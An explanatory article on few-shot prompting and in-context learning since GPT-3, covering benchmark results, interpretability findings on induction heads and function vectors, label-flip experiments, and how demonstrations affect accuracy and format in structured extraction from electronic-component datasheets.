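# Few-shot prompting since GPT-3, and when prompted output can be trusted for structured technical tasks

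## What few-shot prompting is and what GPT-3 showed

Few-shot prompting gets a language model to perform a task by including a few worked examples in the prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it answers. Each example, called a demonstration, pairs an input with its correct output. The model then continues the pattern on a new case, with no change to its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine its behaviour. Researchers call this adaptation in-context learning. The method became famous in 2020 with GPT-3, an OpenAI model large enough that a few dozen demonstrations could sometimes replace a training set of thousands of examples.

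Developers now use prompts to turn free text into structured output, such as a database record, a query or code, which another program must read. Small errors matter more in such output than in an essay, because one wrong number in a record may put the wrong part on a circuit board. Developers therefore need to know how often the output is right and how to check it.

### From tokens to prompts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For GPT-3 the average was about 0.7 words per token, according to Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced it. Given a run of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a textbook, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these single predictions:

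P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The software generates text by picking a next token, appending it to the sequence and repeating. It may pick the most probable token or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. With random draws, the same prompt can produce answers that vary between runs. The software generates a record the same way as a sentence, from left to right, with each token depending on everything before it.

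The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process at once, including both the prompt and the answer. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, or about 1,400 English words.

Before GPT-3, the usual way to adapt a language model to a task was fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights through further training, typically on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Fine-tuning gave strong benchmark results, but each new task needed its own dataset, and a model could learn accidental patterns in that dataset that did not hold elsewhere. Brown and colleagues compared three alternatives that leave the weights unchanged. In zero-shot prompting, the model receives only an instruction. One-shot prompting adds one demonstration, and few-shot prompting adds several. These names are slightly confusing because "few-shot learning" already had a meaning in machine learning.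 Dong, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey on In-context Learning* that the older term covers methods that update a model's parameters using a small number of examples.

Their survey also gives a formal version. The context C consists of an optional instruction I and k demonstrations, each written out with a template s:

C = {I, s(x₁, y₁), …, s(xₖ, yₖ)}

For a new input x, the model M assigns a score f to every candidate answer y in a set Y, and the prediction is the candidate with the highest score. When Y is a short list of labels (positive, negative, neutral), software can score them all, so the answer cannot be malformed. Brown and colleagues scored their multiple-choice tests this way. The possible answers for a record with free text and numbers cannot be listed, so the model has to generate the answer token by token, and it can get the format wrong as well as the content.

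### A datasheet paragraph as a worked case

Manufacturers of electronic components publish datasheets, which state what a part does and within which limits. An engineer who wants to compare hundreds of parts needs those limits in a table. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) describes an internal service at the chipmaker Infineon that uses language models to extract this information. The service has been live as a pilot since early 2026 and had run 126 jobs on datasheets from Infineon and its competitors.

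A small version of the task takes one paragraph and returns a part number, the maximum operating voltage, the lowest and highest operating temperature, and a flag for compliance with RoHS, the European rules that restrict hazardous substances in electronics. The output format is JSON, a plain-text notation for named fields that almost every programming language can read. Here is a zero-shot prompt for an invented voltage regulator:

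```
Extract these fields from the datasheet text and return one JSON object:
part_number (text), max_operating_voltage_v (number, volts),
min_temp_c (number), max_temp_c (number), rohs_compliant (true or false).
```

Text: The QV3318 is a low-dropout regulator for battery-powered
instruments. Recommended input voltage: 2.5 V to 5.5 V. Absolute maximum
input voltage: 6.5 V. The device operates from -40 °C to 125 °C and
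tolerates storage at up to 150 °C. It complies with the RoHS directive.
Record:
```

The correct continuation is:

```
{"part_number": "QV3318", "max_operating_voltage_v": 5.5,
 "min_temp_c": -40, "max_temp_c": 125, "rohs_compliant": true}
```

Two figures in the paragraph could be mistaken for operating limits. The 150 °C is a storage temperature. The 6.5 V is an absolute maximum rating, beyond which the part may suffer damage, and no designer should run the part there. The voltage field should hold the top of the recommended range, and a record with 6.5 there would load without an error but be wrong. The automated circuit-design reviewer described in *DRCY* (2026) uses condensed datasheets that typically list absolute maximum ratings separately from recommended operating conditions.

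The two-shot prompt keeps the instruction and puts two demonstrations, also of invented parts, ahead of the new text:

```
Extract these fields from the datasheet text and return one JSON object:
part_number (text), max_operating_voltage_v (number, volts),
min_temp_c (number), max_temp_c (number), rohs_compliant (true or false).
```

Text: The TS118 temperature sensor runs on a supply of 2.7 V to 3.6 V.
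Supply voltages above 4.0 V may damage it. Operating range: -55 °C to
150 °C. RoHS compliant.
Record: {"part_number": "TS118", "max_operating_voltage_v": 3.6,
 "min_temp_c": -55, "max_temp_c": 150, "rohs_compliant": true}

Text: MD52-A motor driver. Absolute maximum supply voltage 40 V,
recommended supply voltage 8 V to 35 V. Operation from 0 °C to 70 °C,
storage from -40 °C to 125 °C. Contains leaded solder and does not meet
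RoHS requirements.
Record: {"part_number": "MD52-A", "max_operating_voltage_v": 35,
 "min_temp_c": 0, "max_temp_c": 70, "rohs_compliant": false}

Text: The QV3318 is a low-dropout regulator for battery-powered
instruments. Recommended input voltage: 2.5 V to 5.5 V. Absolute maximum
input voltage: 6.5 V. The device operates from -40 °C to 125 °C and
tolerates storage at up to 150 °C. It complies with the RoHS directive.
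Record:
```

The demonstrations settle several points that the instruction leaves open: the output starts with the record, numbers have no units, and when a paragraph lists two voltages, the recommended one goes into the record. Brown and colleagues called the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases because of this sort of ambiguity. For example, someone asked only for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash cannot be sure what columns it should have. But neither of the two demonstrations here covers a manufacturer who does not mention RoHS, so a model given such a paragraph has to guess whether to write false, enter an empty value or leave the field out.

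### What OpenAI measured

Brown and colleagues trained eight models of the same basic design, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (weights), each on 300 billion tokens of text. They used the name GPT-3 only for the largest, which had ten times as many parameters as any earlier language model of its kind. For each test question, they drew demonstrations at random from the task's training set, usually 10 to 100, as many as the context window would hold. They did not update the weights. When a task had a separate development set, they used it to compare a few different numbers of demonstrations, then used the best number on the test set. The few-shot scores therefore depend on somewhat more labelled data than the prompts contain.

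The table shows selected results for the 175-billion-parameter model. F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer, and a perfect match scores 100.

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA: conversational questions about a passage (F1) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| TriviaQA: general knowledge (%) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
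| LAMBADA: last word of a passage (%) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| DROP: questions about a passage that need counting or arithmetic (F1) | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| QuAC: information-seeking dialogue about a passage (F1) | 41.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| RACE-h: high-school English exams (%) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

GPT-3's most prominent result was on TriviaQA. With demonstrations, and answering from its weights alone, it beat a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents. On CoQA, it came within a few points of human performance. The demonstrations added only 3.5 points on CoQA and about 7 on TriviaQA, so GPT-3 achieved most of its performance on these tasks without them.

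LAMBADA is the more instructive result for anyone who needs a fixed format. The answer is always a single word, but the passage doesn't indicate this, so a language model also assigns probability to longer continuations. OpenAI's researchers recast the passages as fill-in-the-blank items and showed GPT-3 several solved ones, which raised accuracy ten points above the zero-shot score. With only one solved item, accuracy fell below the zero-shot score, and the researchers suggest this may be because models need several examples to recognise the pattern. The same format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points. Examples can convey a format, but in 2020 this took several examples and a large model.

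Arithmetic was the cleanest test because only the exact number counted. With demonstrations, GPT-3 solved 100% of two-digit additions and 98.9% of two-digit subtractions. Its accuracy on three-digit problems was 80.2% for addition and 94.2% for subtraction. For both operations, accuracy fell to 25–26% at four digits and 9–10% at five, a drop that the two-digit results did not predict. It solved 29.2% of two-digit multiplications. Memorization does not explain the successes, since a search of the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions found only 17. Wrong answers often came from slips such as a forgotten carry, which produced a plausible number with a wrong digit.

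Demonstrations often helped larger models more. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, few-shot prompting raised the smallest model's average by about 10 points over zero-shot, from 40.6 to 50.2, and GPT-3's by 15, from 58.2 to 73.2. The difference was much larger on an artificial task, removing random symbols inserted between the letters of a word. The smallest model failed almost every time with or without demonstrations, while GPT-3 improved from 8% to 67% with them. Brown and colleagues charted the same trend across 42 benchmarks but warned against treating the aggregate as rigorous. The trend did not hold on some tasks, such as two-digit addition, where the gain from demonstrations fell from 40 points in the 13-billion-parameter model to 23 in GPT-3 because GPT-3 was already near the maximum score without them.

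### Failures, contamination and an open doubt

The bottom three rows of the table are clear failures. They are a reason for concern about the datasheet task, which also consists of reading a passage and returning a value from it. DROP is the most similar to that task because its questions depend on numbers in the text.

GPT-3 did worst when it had to compare two pieces of text. On the word-in-context test (WiC), which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4% with demonstrations, no better than guessing, and rewording the prompt did not fix this. ANLI asks whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and its creators selected questions that fool language models. Guessing would score 33%, and GPT-3 scored 36.8% and 34.0% in the first two rounds of the test and about 40% in the third. Smaller models scored near chance in all three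 rounds. Brown and colleagues suspected that the cause was GPT-3's design, because it processes text only from left to right and cannot go back over the first passage after seeing the second.

GPT-3's good scores could partly reflect memorisation, because OpenAI drew most of the training text from the web, which contains benchmark questions. The researchers tried to remove the overlaps before training, but a bug in the filter left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. They instead built a clean version of each benchmark afterwards, dropping roughly every item that shared a run of 13 words with the training data, and scored the model again. The check flagged more than half the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores barely changed. Scores fell by about three points on two benchmarks, PIQA (everyday physics) and the Winograd pronoun test, and the published tables mark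 both with an asterisk. This is reasonable evidence that memorisation did not produce the main results, although the researchers acknowledge that the clean items may have been easier, which would hide an effect.

The same worry applies to datasheets, because manufacturers put them online. A model may return the right voltage because the part was in its training data, which doesn't show how well it will read the datasheet of a newly released part. To guard against this, Ye and Lin included a discontinued current sensor because little about it was likely to be in any model's training data.

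Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 learned a new task from the demonstrations in its prompt or recognised one from its training, and they thought the answer probably varied by task. The ability to translate must come from training, since 64 sentence pairs in a prompt cannot teach French. Unscrambling made-up letter strings looks more like learning from the prompt, because the model could rarely do it without demonstrations and such strings seldom occur in ordinary text, though the researchers could not confirm this. A datasheet prompt probably involves both. Any large model's training data includes many voltages and much JSON, but a house rule that a particular field takes the recommended maximum appears only in the prompt. If demonstrations mainly trigger a familiar task, the model may carry out the familiar version and miss the rule.

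### What changed after GPT-3

The first big change was instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning a model on many tasks phrased as instructions so that it follows new ones. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Google researchers tuned a 137-billion-parameter model, FLAN, this way and tested it on kinds of tasks held out of the tuning. With no demonstrations, FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and beat few-shot GPT-3 by a wide margin on several, including ANLI. FLAN also reads from left to right, so that design cannot fully explain GPT-3's trouble with comparisons.

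Next came chain-of-thought demonstrations, which Dong and colleagues describe as worked examples that include the intermediate steps between input and answer. In the datasheet prompt, such a demonstration would note that 40 V is an absolute maximum and 35 V the recommended limit before giving the record. Developers later trained reasoning models to write out intermediate reasoning before the final answer, whether or not the prompt shows them how. Xiao and Zhu report significant gains on complex reasoning tasks from this extra computation at answering time.

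Context windows also grew. GPT-3's could hold perhaps a dozen demonstrations of the datasheet task. The models that Ye and Lin tested in 2026 could take a complete datasheet of up to 65 pages in one call.

### Average accuracy and the single record

Every GPT-3 figure above is an average over a test set, so it doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Suppose two extraction systems each process the same 100 datasheets ten times, and each gets 90% of the records right. The first fails on the same ten datasheets every time, perhaps those that list the absolute maximum before the recommended range. The second fails once on each datasheet over the ten runs. An engineer can find out what the first system's ten problem datasheets have in common and send similar ones to a person. With the second system, any record from a single run could be wrong, and the type of datasheet doesn't help the engineer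 decide which records to check.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) defines accuracy as the share of all runs that end in a correct answer, and consistency as the share of questions that a model gets right in all ten runs. On 100 commonsense brainteasers, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking had an accuracy of 80.3% and a consistency of 74.0%. The much weaker GPT-4o Mini had an accuracy of 39.7% and a consistency of 24.0%. The same definitions apply to datasheets, but the sizes of these gaps will not carry over because brainteasers are a very different task.

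A model can also be consistently wrong, and some measures of reliability separate consistency from accuracy. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied agents, systems in which a model carries out a task over many steps. They measured consistency by taking the success rate p on each task over repeated runs and averaging (2p − 1)² across tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. They combined this with other measures, such as how well an agent handles rephrased instructions and how well its stated confidence matches its results. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

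Strong models do better on datasheets themselves. Ye and Lin ran 25 extraction tasks three times each, using a small set of hand-picked values from three components. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 got all 25 right in every run. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weights model, got 23, then 19, then 15. Its average of 19 does not show that only 13 of the 25 tasks had the same outcome in all three runs. The problem was how the serving software handled the model's reasoning mode. With reasoning switched off, the model scored 25, 24 and 24.

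## How a model picks up a task from demonstrations

Brown and colleagues could not say whether GPT-3 learned a new task from its prompt or recognised one from its training. Later researchers traced the computation inside smaller models and gave models demonstrations with wrong labels. They found that models both learn tasks from the prompt and recognise tasks from training. How much a model relies on the demonstrations rather than on what it learned in training depends on the task, the model and the number of demonstrations.

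### Copying from earlier in the prompt

The models in these studies are transformers, which keep a vector (a list of numbers) for every token and revise it layer by layer. A model has dozens to thousands of attention heads, which move information from one token to another. Each head derives three more vectors from each token's vector, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of each token so far, which gives every token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The head then adds the weighted average of the tokens' values to the current token's vector.

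Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that complete repeated patterns. Take the sequence "red 7 blue 4 red". A model with an induction head predicts 7 next, in three steps:

1. In an early layer, one head copies each token's identity into the vector of the token after it. The vector at 7 now records that "red" came before it.
2. At the final "red", a head in a later layer compares its query with those records and gives most of its weight to 7.
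3. The same head copies 7 to the current position, which raises the probability of 7 as the next token.

The head in steps 2 and 3 is called an induction head. It also works on random tokens, because it relies only on a match, not on which words usually go together. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) explains that the mechanism takes two layers because 7 and the second "red" share no information until step 1 has run. The researchers trained a simplified two-layer transformer to match items with labels, and its error fell as three parameters grew, one for each step.

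In the datasheet prompt, an induction head could supply the opening of the record, since the same characters followed "Record:" in both demonstrations. The model also has to copy part numbers such as QV3318 exactly. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words by meaning. When the researchers disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied verbatim.

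Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads account for most in-context learning. Across 34 transformers, the heads formed early in training, just as the models became much better at using earlier text. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of that ability, but the evidence for large models was only correlational. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much easier the 500th token of a text was to predict than the 50th, rather than by few-shot accuracy.

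### A vector that stands for the task

Copying cannot explain a prompt that pairs "hot" with "cold" and "tall" with "short" and then gives "early", because the answer "late" appears nowhere in it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for a trace of the task itself. They ran GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on many prompts for one task and averaged each head's output at the last token. Next they shuffled the labels so that the demonstrations no longer showed the task, and restored the averages one head at a time. A head's score is the probability that this gives back to the correct answer y:

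score(head) = P(y | shuffled prompt, head's output set to its average) − P(y | shuffled prompt)

"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" takes the ten attention heads with the largest causal effect on the answer and sums their average outputs into one vector, the function vector. It then adds this vector to a middle layer while GPT-J processes a single word with no demonstrations. Accuracy on six simple tasks, including antonyms, capitals and plurals, rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. For Llama 2 70B it rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only inputs that the model got right with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of its few-shot ability the vector carries. The vector had much less effect when added to late layers, which suggests that it triggers a computation in later layers and does not contain the answer itself.

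*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two mechanisms in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Yin and Steinhardt disabled one group of heads at a time, sparing heads that belonged to both. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads hurt it badly. Olsson and colleagues' measure gave the opposite ranking in all but the smallest models, so much of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

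### Weighing candidate tasks

Function vectors suggest that demonstrations select a task the model can already perform. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, had given that idea a mathematical form. A web page usually stays on one subject and in one style, so a model that predicts its words well must infer from the opening what sort of document it is. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property a concept, and argue that a model treats a few-shot prompt the same way:

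p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The model's prediction is an average over every concept, weighted by each concept's probability given the prompt. As demonstrations accumulate, the weight moves to the concept that fits them.

With only two candidates, the integral becomes a sum. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model considers two versions of the voltage field, "top of the recommended range" and "highest voltage in the text". Before any demonstrations, it gives the first a probability of 0.2 and the second 0.8. Each version produces its own answer 90% of the time and the other version's answer 10% of the time. The TS118 demonstration records 3.6 V, the recommended limit. Under Bayes' rule, each prior is multiplied by the probability of that answer, which gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the recommended version and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08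 for the other. Dividing 0.18 by the total of 0.26 raises the probability of the recommended version to 0.69.

| Demonstrations in the prompt | Probability of the "recommended" version | Probability of answering 5.5 V for the QV3318 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| TS118 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| TS118 and MD52-A | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Both, plus a third that wrongly records an absolute maximum | 0.69 | 0.65 |

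Each correct demonstration multiplies the odds by nine, and the wrong one divides them by nine. If a demonstration's paragraph gave only the recommended range, the odds would not change, because both versions predict the same answer. Xie and colleagues prove more generally that the weight of every wrong concept shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations.

The proof by Xie and colleagues assumes that hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes, generate the training text, that the model has learned their statistics perfectly, and that the prompt's task is among the concepts in training. The task must also differ enough from the others for the model to identify it, even though a prompt made of unrelated examples looks unlike the training text. The theory describes an ideal learner, and Xie and colleagues tested it on small models and artificial data, so it is not a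 measurement of GPT-3.

Selection and copying can both arise in the same kind of network. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to continue sequences from a fixed set of random processes. When the set was small, the network identified which process had generated the sequence and used the statistics it had stored for that process, much as in the Bayesian account. When the set was large, the network developed an induction head and estimated the statistics from the sequence itself, which also worked for processes outside the training set.

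### A circuit for labelling sentences

The most detailed account so far comes from Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They studied prompts like this one:

```
The screen cracked within a week -> bar
Setup took two minutes and it works well -> foo
The battery died on the first trip -> bar
Best purchase I have made all year -> foo
The hinge snapped when I opened it ->
```

Nothing in a model's training links "bar" with complaints, so the link has to come from the prompt. Gao and Gao traced how three open models without instruction tuning, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, make this link. They scored each prompt by its margin, which is the natural logarithm of the correct label's probability minus the natural logarithm of the other label's probability. A margin of 2 nats means the model gives the correct label about seven times the probability of the other.

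The model uses the label tokens as memory slots. In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence, such as complaint or praise, into the vector of the label that follows it. At the final arrow, other heads compute the class of the new sentence. About ninety heads in the upper layers, called readers, compare this class with the stored classes and copy the labels where they match. Readers are induction heads that match sentence classes instead of tokens.

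Gao and Gao established this with pairs of prompts that differed in one respect. They patched activity from one prompt into the run of the other and measured how much of the difference in the answer this reproduced. Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt shifted the margin in Qwen3-4B by −7.18 nats, and patching only the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86% of that shift. Replacing one of the six sentences with a sentence of the opposite class, while keeping the labels the same, shifted the margin by −2.87 nats. The activity at the label tokens in the same layers accounted for −2.35 of this. In the eight most selective readers, the effect of replacing the sentence came through the keys (−0.55), not the values (+0.10). Replacing the sentence with another of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats. A slot thus stores the label as its value and the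 sentence's class as its key, and little else about the sentence affects the answer.

The reader heads work as a group. Disabling twenty of them worsened performance by 0.74 nats, while disabling any single one worsened it by at most 0.09. Disabling twenty random heads from the same layers changed almost nothing. Twenty reader heads accounted for 60% of the effect of changing a sentence's class in Qwen3-4B, all of it in SmolLM3, and about half in Llama.

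Another signal, the gate, controls whether the readers use the slots. Sixteen heads in the early layers detect whether any label has occurred twice. If none has, the readers put most of their weight on the first token of the prompt and copy no label. The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. The gate's strength varies between models. When no label repeated, Qwen3-4B still produced one of the labels for 10% of prompts and Llama for 67%.

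The last group of heads, the brakes, lowers the probability of the most recent label, which offsets the readers' bias towards recent slots. Disabling 24 of these heads raised the average margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, but left the model biased towards the last label in the prompt.

This evidence is strong, but only for a narrow task. The prompts had two classes, short sentences, labels of one or two tokens and at most twelve demonstrations. Gao and Gao found the same parts in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and in the instruction-tuned version of the 4-billion model, but they tested nothing larger. Their formula for the readers' attention, fitted to twelve demonstrations, failed at eighteen. The datasheet task also differs in kind, because 5.5 V appears in neither demonstration and the model has to take it from the new paragraph.

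In Gao and Gao's experiments, the models never learned classes that depended on the third letter of a word or on rules about digits, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. Gao and Gao also found no sign that the models represented those classes internally. When they wrote a class of this type into the slots by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. A small model might also fail to learn that a particular third character in a company's part numbers marks automotive grade, so the company would do better to put that rule in ordinary code.

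### Random labels and flipped labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether demonstrations need correct labels to be useful. The study covered six models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 demonstrations per prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered most models' scores by 0 to 5 percentage points. Swapping the input texts for unrelated sentences usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points, and swapping the labels for random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly convey the possible labels, the type of text and the format, rather than the mapping from inputs to outputs.

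In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels in the demonstrations, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and negative reviews "positive". They still scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the demonstrations would score far below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models' scores barely changed, and GPT-3 fell only to the level of guessing. Google's largest PaLM model went as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned counterpart, Flan-PaLM, did not fall clearly below chance. Instruction tuning doesn't always prevent a drop below chance, since text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned.

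Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the random-label test on Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models with as many demonstrations as would fit. They recorded the probability of the correct label as well as accuracy. Wherever a model could do the task, random labels almost always lowered that probability, even when accuracy hardly changed. They also asked the models to identify which of two of the paper's authors had written a private message, a task no model could have seen in training. All but one of the models beat guessing, so those models had learned something new from the prompt. With flipped labels, the models followed the new mapping better than chance, but they were less certain than with normal labels, and more demonstrations did not close the gap.

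These results are consistent if random labels are distinguished from flipped ones. In a two-class task, about half of all random labels are correct. In the Bayesian example, each correct label multiplies the odds by nine and each wrong one divides them by nine, so the evidence roughly cancels and the model relies on what it already knew. Its accuracy therefore stays high on a familiar task such as judging reviews. Flipped labels all support the reversed labeling, and a model that gives the prompt enough weight will follow them. The model may also consider a third possibility, that the labels are arbitrary, which would explain the drop in confidence that Kossen and colleagues measured. Min and colleagues could easily have missed this drop, because they measured accuracy, stopped at 16 demonstrations and tested only one model above 20 billion parameters.

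Kossen and colleagues still reject two of Wei and colleagues' claims, that small models ignore flipped labels and that large ones can override their training. Gao and Gao's measurements suggest a gradual change with model size. They split the margin into a part that follows the demonstrations and a part that follows the ordinary meaning of the label words. When the labels are flipped, the second part counts against the first. The two parts were almost equal in the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, at 1.07 and 1.10 nats, and were 3.90 and 2.85 nats in the 8-billion-parameter model. Both models contained the same types of heads, and only the balance between them differed. None of these experiments covers the large reasoning models of 2026, so the effect sizes may not carry over.

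### Wrong demonstrations and unintended patterns

The random-label result is a poor reason to tolerate mistakes in demonstrations. It comes from familiar tasks with a short list of answers, where the model could fall back on its training. That training would not have taught it a house rule about which voltage to record. Scattered errors partly cancel, but a capable model is likely to copy a consistent error, such as entering the absolute maximum in every demonstration, because it looks exactly like a rule.

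Even one error in the demonstrations can matter. In Gao and Gao's experiment, one mismatched sentence among six changed the odds between the two labels by a factor of about 18 in Qwen3-4B. The effect depended heavily on the prompts. In SmolLM3 and Llama, changing one sentence's class shifted the odds by a factor of about 2 to 8 on some sets of prompts, and by 1.4 or less on another. Kossen and colleagues found that models give more weight to demonstrations near the new input, so an error in the last one may have the largest effect.

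Using labels against their everyday meaning is also risky. If a company uses "critical" for its lowest priority, the demonstrations have to override the word's usual meaning. Kossen and colleagues found that models learned neutral labels such as A and B faster than reversed ones. Renaming the field values in the prompt and translating them back in code avoids the conflict.

Correct demonstrations can also teach the wrong rule. In the two-shot datasheet prompt, the TS118 text mentions 2.7, 3.6 and 4.0 V and the record has 3.6, while the MD52-A text mentions 40, 8 and 35 V and the record has 35. Both records fit the intended rule, the top of the recommended range, but they also fit "the second-highest voltage in the text". The two rules give the same answer for the QV3318, so a correct answer there doesn't show which one the model learned. They give different answers for a datasheet that says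 only "operates from 3.0 V to 3.6 V", where the intended rule gives 3.6 and the other gives 3.0. A third demonstration whose text has no absolute maximum would rule out the unintended reading.

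## Choosing demonstrations, and deciding whether to use any

GPT-3 usually did better with demonstrations than without. Newer models follow plain instructions well enough that a developer should first check whether demonstrations improve the output. If they do, the developer then has to choose how many to include, which ones, and in what order. Many of the best-known findings on these choices come from GPT-3 and other models of its time, and some no longer hold.

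### Better format or better answers

Demonstrations can raise a test score by helping the model get more items right, or by getting it to give the same answers in a form that the scoring program can read. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the two effects separately in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*. They tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, using randomly chosen demonstrations. Each demonstrated solution ended with four hash marks and the final number. To extract the model's answers, they used either a program that searched the reply for the hash-mark pattern or a prompt that told the model to return only the final number. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B.

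| Demonstrations | Program searches for the pattern (%) | Model returns only the number (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 86.9 |
| 2 | 14.7 | 85.8 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 87.6 |
| 8 | 72.9 | 86.4 |
| 16 | 81.1 | 84.5 |

The right-hand column shows that Qwen could solve the problems from the start, so the gains in the middle column reflect its slow adoption of the hash marks. With one demonstration, an explicit instruction about the answer format raised the pattern-matching score from 3.0% to 83.3%. With no demonstrations, Qwen scored 88.6%.

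Mathstral-7B, a model tuned for mathematics, lost more, scoring 83.8% zero-shot and at most 74.2% with demonstrations from the dataset. Pushkin and colleagues think that imitating someone else's style of solution distracts the model from the problem. Their best evidence is that Mathstral lost almost nothing when the demonstrations were its own correct solutions, scoring 83.6% with sixteen of them. The case against demonstrations is weaker for Qwen. The paper's text gives 83.4% as Qwen's best score with dataset demonstrations, but its results table lists the 87.6% shown above, only one point below zero-shot. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 67.3% to about 80% with demonstrations, but it reached 81.4% without any when the prompt included "Let's think step by step".

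Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found a similar confusion in widely used test software. The scripts took the last number in a reply as the answer, but models without demonstrations often put their answer inside a LaTeX box command, so the scripts marked correct answers wrong. With the scripts corrected, recent models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families generally did as well or better without demonstrations. Replacing half the tokens in the demonstrations with "XXX" barely affected Qwen2.5-72B, which suggests that it mostly ignored the demonstrations. Older or very small models, such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, still solved more problems with demonstrations.

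However, school mathematics suits zero-shot prompting because the problem contains every fact the model needs and training has already covered the method. But a datasheet prompt also has to convey house rules.

### When demonstrations lower accuracy

*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest average loss from adding demonstrations. Fourteen models read the commentary on a football shootout and named the winner, under the ordinary rules or one of six altered versions, such as one that awarded a point for every miss. Average accuracy fell from 94.6% zero-shot to 81.8% with three demonstrations.

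The comparison is slightly biased against demonstrations, because all the few-shot questions came from the half that the models found harder. Even if that half contained every zero-shot error, zero-shot accuracy on it would be about 89%, so question difficulty explains at most about 5 of the 13 points. The strange rules don't explain the drop either, since accuracy also fell by 12 points under the ordinary rules. Albright and colleagues suggest that the models were unfamiliar with their prompt layout. The content of the demonstrations could also matter. The prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, and demonstrations that showed only answers would have contradicted it.

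The models behind these averages differed widely. When misses scored, Gemma 2 27B fell from 48% to 7%, while Qwen2.5-72B rose from 96% to 100%. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra, made no mistakes zero-shot but averaged between 91% and 99% with demonstrations, depending on the rules.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on generics, statements such as "birds fly" that allow exceptions. The models answered yes or no to whether a conclusion follows by default. Weak models gained most from demonstrations: Llama 2 7B rose by 28.7 points from 51.2%, and Claude 3 Haiku by 25.1 points from 50.8%. Of the seven models that scored above 90% zero-shot, six gained between 0.7 and 2.8 points and Claude 3 Opus lost 6.8. Part of this pattern is a ceiling effect, since a model at 96% can gain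 only four points.

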